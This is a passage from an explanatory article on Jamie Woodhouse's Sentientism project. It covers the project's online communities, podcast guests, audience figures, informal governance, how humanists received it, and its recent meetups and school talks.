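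It is not clear how many people did this work. Woodhouse wrote in one Effective Altruism Forum comment that he was working "rather amateurishly" to raise awareness, and in another that "we're building online communities in various places". He named no co-founder in either. Most likely he started the main groups himself and other members helped, though someone else could have opened one or two.

The Facebook group was the largest. Woodhouse counted people from 56 countries in it at one point, though he called the community "new and small". He also opened a Sentientism page on WT.Social, an ad-free social network founded by Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia, and told Sentientism's readers that the network was "a minnow" beside Facebook and Twitter. This page was one of the later additions, since WT.Social launched in late 2019.

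### Talks and guest interviews

Before he had his own podcast, Woodhouse was a guest on other people's. One of the first recorded conversations, nearly three hours long, was with Jay Shapiro, an American film-maker who directed the documentary *Islam and the Future of Tolerance*. By Woodhouse's account, Shapiro declared himself a Sentientist before they finished, and had probably been one all along. Shapiro became a long-standing member of the group.

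In his summary of an interview about animal advocacy with the podcast Beyond Species, Woodhouse wrote that vegans and opponents of speciesism are generally sentientist because they give moral consideration to all sentient beings. This is Ryder's definition of sentientism, which leaves out the naturalism that Woodhouse includes in his own.

The Association of Black Humanists, a British group, invited Woodhouse to speak and take questions at one of its regular meetings. The meeting took place on Zoom, so it was probably in the spring or summer of 2020. Around the same time, he announced a debate on Kialo, a website where users set out arguments for and against a claim. The claim was that Sentientism is "the Optimal Universal Worldview", which goes well beyond the simple baseline he had defended to effective altruists.

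His later hosts that year were less closely tied to humanism or animal advocacy. He spoke with Ben Cattaneo on the podcast All Things Risk and appeared on the Future Design Podcast. He also took open questions at "Ask a Philosopher", an online version of an event usually held at the Burning Man festival in Nevada. The questions included whether morality needs a foundation or can emerge from negotiation. On John Lamberton's show The Bridge, he spoke mostly about his personal views and warned that "many Sentientists will disagree" with them. In November, two staff members of The Humane League UK, an animal welfare charity, organised a free public online talk on fish sentience for his community.

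## How did the project become a podcast and an international network?

In the autumn of 2020 Woodhouse began recording his own interviews and publishing them on YouTube as Sentientist Conversations. His first guest was Carole Raphaelle Davis, an actress, singer, author and activist. A podcast followed soon afterwards. He wrote on the Sentientism website that it would start with the audio from the YouTube videos, and Davis was again the first guest.

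The post has no date, but in the site's archive it comes a few places after Woodhouse's notice of an interview on another podcast, Future Based, whose episode *Sentientism* came out on 10 November 2020. He then published about ten more conversations before his New Year greeting, so he almost certainly launched the podcast in November 2020, probably around the middle of the month. In September 2022 he told Hirtenfelder that the podcast had been going for 18 months, which would mean a launch in March 2021. But episode 33 had already come out on 24 February 2021, according to My Podcast Data's dated episode list, *Sentientism (Jamie Woodhouse)*.

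### From two questions to four

Woodhouse built the conversations on two questions, "what's real?" and "what matters?", which match the two halves of his definition. The first is about how guests decide what to believe, and most answer it by describing the religion they grew up with and what became of their belief in it. The second is about their ethics.

In episode 33, which is typical, the British animal rights author Kim Stallwood talked about his working-class Church of England childhood, his break with Christianity and the job in a chicken slaughterhouse that led him to give up meat in 1974. Stallwood (2021) wrote in *Sentientism Podcast* that Woodhouse had asked him about the beliefs underlying his animal rights work, and that he had touched on things he does not normally discuss in public. He said this made the podcast different from two animal advocacy podcasts he had recently been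 on.

During 2022 and 2023 Woodhouse also began asking "who matters?", and he later added "how can we make a better world?" Asking "who matters?" improved the conversations because it makes guests say which beings their ethics covers, the point on which Sentientism differs from humanism. A utilitarian and a believer in rights will answer "what matters?" differently, but both could answer it without mentioning animals. "Who matters?" has also come to take up the most time. In the January 2026 conversation with the novelist Ray Nayler, it ran for 32 minutes and "what's real?" for nine, according to the timings in the Apple listing for the podcast, *Sentientism*.

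### The guests and how Woodhouse found them

The early guests had little in common professionally. The next guests after Davis were A.J. Jacobs, an American journalist who writes bestsellers about experiments on himself, and Joe Wills, a lecturer in law and rights. John Adenitire, a legal academic, described going from devout Pentecostalist Sunday school teacher in Nigeria to atheist and vegan. David Pearce, a philosopher who co-founded the transhumanist organisation now called Humanity+, argued that compassion is not enough and that "we need to systematise benevolence". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, suggested that humans might one day have to beg AIs for their own "sentient rights".

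Woodhouse found many of his guests by asking. He kept an email list of academics, activists, celebrities, lawyers and others whom he had, in his words, "spammed so far about Sentientism". Around the time of the launch, he sent them an update, also posted on the Sentientism website, in which he thanked the first five guests for being "guinea pigs" and offered to interview anyone on the list. In the October update, *Sentientism Movement*, Woodhouse (2021) repeated the offer and admitted that the guests so far had been mostly academics and activists. He hoped for more celebrities and asked for introductions to the singer Billie Eilish, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, among others. Guests also introduced him to people they knew. Zoe Weil, who had been on twice, put him in touch with Tom Cledwyn, whose project gives people $500 each to do something generous.

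People who accept an invitation like this are likely to be sympathetic already. Woodhouse wrote that the first five guests were all committed to evidence, reason and moral consideration for all sentient beings. Some later guests were not Sentientists by his definition. David Clough, a theologian and Methodist preacher who appeared in November 2025, said that faith and intellectual inquiry had always felt to him like a single project. Anita Krajnc of the Plant Based Treaty, a campaign for plant-based food systems, told Woodhouse in June 2023 that trees and forests have rights in themselves, a view he rejects. The number of episodes is therefore not a reliable measure of the number of supporters, even among the guests.

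### The audience figures

Woodhouse reports the project's numbers himself, in updates and in posts on its Telegram channel, a public message feed. The table draws on the launch update, the October 2021 update, Woodhouse (2022) in *Sentientism Movement*, and the announcement of a new website in *Sentientism Updates* (Woodhouse, 2023). It also uses Sentientism's undated post *Top 10 Conversations* and later Telegram posts. Several episode numbers come from dated listings, including *Sentientism* on the site of iROAR, a network of animal podcasts. A dash means that no figure was found for that date.

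| Date | Latest episode | Podcast downloads, total | YouTube subscribers | Members and signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | 6 conversations | – | – | – |
| October 2021 | 75 | – | – | – |
| November 2022 | about 134 | – | – | – |
| Late February 2023 | 145 | – | – | 1,999 in the Facebook group |
| June 2023 | about 157 | 41,000 | 1,584 | 353 on the "Wall of Sentientists" |
| Undated, after June 2023 | 189 | 56,000 | 14,000 | – |
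| About November 2025 | about 238 | 75,000 | – | 2,000 in the Reddit group |

In June 2023 the podcast had about 41,000 downloads across 157 episodes, or roughly 260 per episode. Many episodes must have had fewer, because older ones have had longer to collect downloads and well-known guests probably account for more than their share. Woodhouse was open about the small scale when he announced the 75,000 total on the Sentientism Telegram channel, writing "No, not per episode, in total."

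Downloads can also outnumber listeners, because someone who downloaded all 157 episodes would count 157 times, and podcast apps often download episodes that nobody plays. The YouTube figures give a rough idea of how long people watch. By June 2023 the channel had 65,000 views and 10,000 hours of watch time, or about nine minutes per view, while most of the conversations last an hour or more.

Between June 2023 and the undated post, the YouTube channel gained about 12,400 subscribers and 102,000 views, or one new subscriber for every eight views, compared with one for every 41 before that. Woodhouse does not explain the change. He may have advertised the channel, or a few popular videos may have attracted subscribers. The audience for the conversations probably did not grow ninefold, because podcast downloads rose by only about a third over the same period.

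None of these figures measures how many people hold the view. The Facebook group is open to people who disagree, so an unknown number of its 1,999 members are not Sentientists. The wall comes closest, since everyone on it has chosen to declare themselves a Sentientist, but nobody checks whether they meet either half of the definition. It must also leave out a great many people who meet both halves. On the Sentientism website's *Groups* page, Woodhouse writes that millions of people are sentientists and that most of them have never heard the word. That is plausible, because atheists who are vegan for ethical reasons are not rare, but he cites no survey, and the wall and download counts can't test his claim.

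The claim to be international has better support, though it too is easy to overrate. When Woodhouse posted the figure of 1,999 members on the Sentientism Telegram channel, he put the number of countries at 100, up from 56. One member is enough to add a country, and an even spread would put only about 20 members in each.

### A network without an organisation

Woodhouse told Park in 2023 that a sentientist movement existed but was "anarchic, informal, unorganised", with "no governance, no money, no membership". Nobody has to join anything to be a Sentientist, and the only rule Woodhouse recognises is the definition itself.

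Volunteers set up and run many of the groups. Philip M. Powell started the one on Discord, a chat service, and Bradley Dorfan the one on Quora, a question-and-answer site. Another group, on the encrypted messaging service Signal, is for people who could be at risk if they openly held the view. A volunteer called Graham did post-production on many of the early podcast episodes. Woodhouse has less control over the network than an organisation's director would, and he regularly reminds people that he speaks only for himself. Future Based still introduced him in 2020 as the "(unwilfully) declared spokesman" of Sentientism. The description was fair, since he hosts the podcast, writes the updates and speaks for the worldview on other people's shows.

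"No money" was nearly accurate. The project has some income from donations and sales, but nothing suggests that it adds up to a salary. In June 2023, a month after Park published the interview, Woodhouse thanked two people, Denise and Tarabella, for helping with production costs through Patreon, a site for making regular donations. By October 2025 he was thanking five supporters by name, some of whom gave through YouTube or Ko-fi, another donation site. He also sells mugs and T-shirts, and earns "a quid or two" when someone buys a guest's book through the project's online bookshop.

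The lack of governance may not last. In an update for the second London meetup (Sentientism, 2025), Woodhouse wrote that he was considering setting up a UK charity to give the work "a little more structure and governance" and perhaps some funding and staff. He had drafted a constitution and was thinking about trustees. By early March 2026 he had applied and the regulator already had questions, according to Sentientism's *Lunch (or just a drink) in London on 15th March*. A charity would have legally responsible trustees, so his 2023 description would no longer fit the whole project, though it could still apply to the groups, which do not need to belong to the charity.

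### How humanists responded

Woodhouse had been addressing humanists since his first article, and he reached many more of them in autumn 2021, when the American Humanist Association's magazine, The Humanist, published the article he had written with Amy Halpern-Laff. It presents sentientism as a way to expand humanism rather than a rival to it. Woodhouse and Halpern-Laff quote the association's commitment to the "continued refinement and advancement of the humanist worldview" and ask readers to act on it. Their main practical proposal is that humanist organisations serve only plant-based food. Halpern-Laff had already started Green Sunday, a programme that applies this idea to the day when many communities meet, and several humanist communities had begun to adopt it.

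The 40% figure for vegetarian and vegan humanists appears again in the article, this time with a source, a 2019 show of hands by an audience of about a thousand people in the UK. A single audience is weak evidence about humanists in general.

The magazine printed the article without committing the association to the article's proposal. Likewise, the American Ethical Union, a federation of non-religious congregations, did not commit itself to the proposal by hosting an online "Sentientism Salon" with Woodhouse, Halpern-Laff and Hugh Taft-Morales. Woodhouse's notice on the Sentientism website dates the event to 16 February without a year, but the notice falls between episodes from November 2021 and spring 2022, so the year was 2022. In Britain, Woodhouse spoke to Dorset Humanists on "Taking Humanism to the Next Level", as he reported on the Sentientism Telegram channel, and to Central London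 Humanists in April 2023.

Some individuals went further than their organisations. Peter Tatchell, the British human rights campaigner, predicted in episode 76, in autumn 2021, that "humanism will evolve into Sentientism". A year later the humanist philosopher A.C. Grayling told Woodhouse, "I agree wholeheartedly with Sentientism." Adenitire, one of the earliest guests, had become a trustee of Humanists UK by the time he returned in December 2025 to discuss constitutions that protect animals. These are significant endorsements of the ethics, but the agreement of a few prominent people on a podcast devoted to the idea is weak evidence for Tatchell's forecast about the whole humanist movement. The change to the Amsterdam Declaration is better evidence, though it shows humanists extending their concern to animals while still calling their view humanism.

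Outright refusals are harder to find. The clearest is still from Advocatus, the humanist on the Center for Inquiry forum, who liked the idea but thought humanism had enough trouble already. Park, who edits a secularist magazine, never said whether she accepted Sentientism, but in several of her questions she put the case for keeping human beings at the centre.

Park objected, for instance, to Woodhouse's comparison of eating animals with racism. She said that racism involves one human harming another, whereas all humans can share in the food, clothing and culture that depend on animals. Woodhouse replied that a racist could defend racism in the same way, by counting the benefits to the oppressors and leaving out the people they oppress. He is right that a benefit to one group doesn't justify harming another, but his reply assumes that animals count in the way that people do, and Park was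 arguing that they may not.

Park also suggested that a gradual, voluntary fall in the human population would help the environment more than veganism, because it would reduce every kind of environmental damage, not only that from farming. Woodhouse was wary because past attempts at large reductions had involved "abject horror". He preferred to focus on the roughly 100 billion farmed land animals, and said that a worldwide switch to plant-based farming would free three quarters of agricultural land. He accepted that ethical population policies and veganism could complement each other, but added that his main objection to animal farming is not environmental.

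The sharpest difference with traditional humanism came up when Park asked Woodhouse, who had said that no species has intrinsic value, whether he would be equally content for humans to die out. He said it would be a shame, because human lives have value and because people might one day relieve the suffering of wild animals. But he values individual human beings, "not humanity as a species or as a construct". This gives a humanist who feels loyalty to humanity as a whole, including its history and its future, a reason to decline his proposal even if they don't doubt that animals feel pain.

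### The project in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025 the communities existed almost entirely online. Woodhouse used the Sentientism Telegram channel to announce the first in-person meetup, in London on Sunday 27 July 2025. The calendar listed four more, organised by a volunteer named Michael, for 25 October, 7 December, 25 January and 15 March. Michael also looks after the Sentientism England group. Woodhouse reported on Telegram that a Canadian group had opened on Facebook in late 2025. London has its own WhatsApp group.

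Michael also arranged the first global online meetup, scheduled for 9 May 2026. Sentientism's event page *Sentientist online meet-up* lists 26 attendees at an online discussion of education but gives no date, so it may describe that meetup or a later one. Sentientism's *Sentientist Afternoon* lists eight for a gathering on 17 May at a pub in Homerton, London. These counts may include people who signed up but didn't attend. Either way, very few of the people in the online groups have met.

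The podcast slowed down while Woodhouse worked on a book, provisionally called *Everything and Everyone*. He published more than one episode a week in the podcast's first year, but about one a fortnight by the end of 2025. He had drafted some 50,000 words of the book by October 2025, and in early 2026 he was waiting to hear from publishers, with low expectations. The podcast's numbering had reached 247 by then or soon afterwards. That total is slightly higher than the number of interviews he has conducted, because episode 247, listed on the same host page as Sentientism's *I'm so happy to be doing the right thing* (2022), is a recording of Woodhouse as a guest on another show, Brain Shaman.

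Schools have become a larger part of the work, and Woodhouse calls speaking in them "probably the purest fun Sentientism thing I do". He has run sessions for trainee teachers at University College London and is slowly recruiting other volunteer speakers. In an article for religious education teachers, published on 30 April 2026, he argues that Sentientism belongs in lessons on non-religious worldviews. About half of people in the UK now say they hold such a worldview. Woodhouse suggests that teachers introduce Al-Ma'arri, a blind Arab poet who lived about a thousand years ago, challenged religious belief and wrote about the ethics of what is now called veganism.

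Woodhouse is less careful with his living examples. The article offers teachers "modern sentientist thinkers like Greta Thunberg, Billie Eilish, Peter Singer and Joaquin Phoenix". Singer has argued for the ethical half of the view since the 1970s and has been a guest on the podcast. Thunberg and Eilish were among the celebrities Woodhouse had hoped to reach in October 2021, when he wrote only that many of them "seem to think in this way". A teacher who used the list unchanged would be presenting Woodhouse's guess about their beliefs as something they had said.
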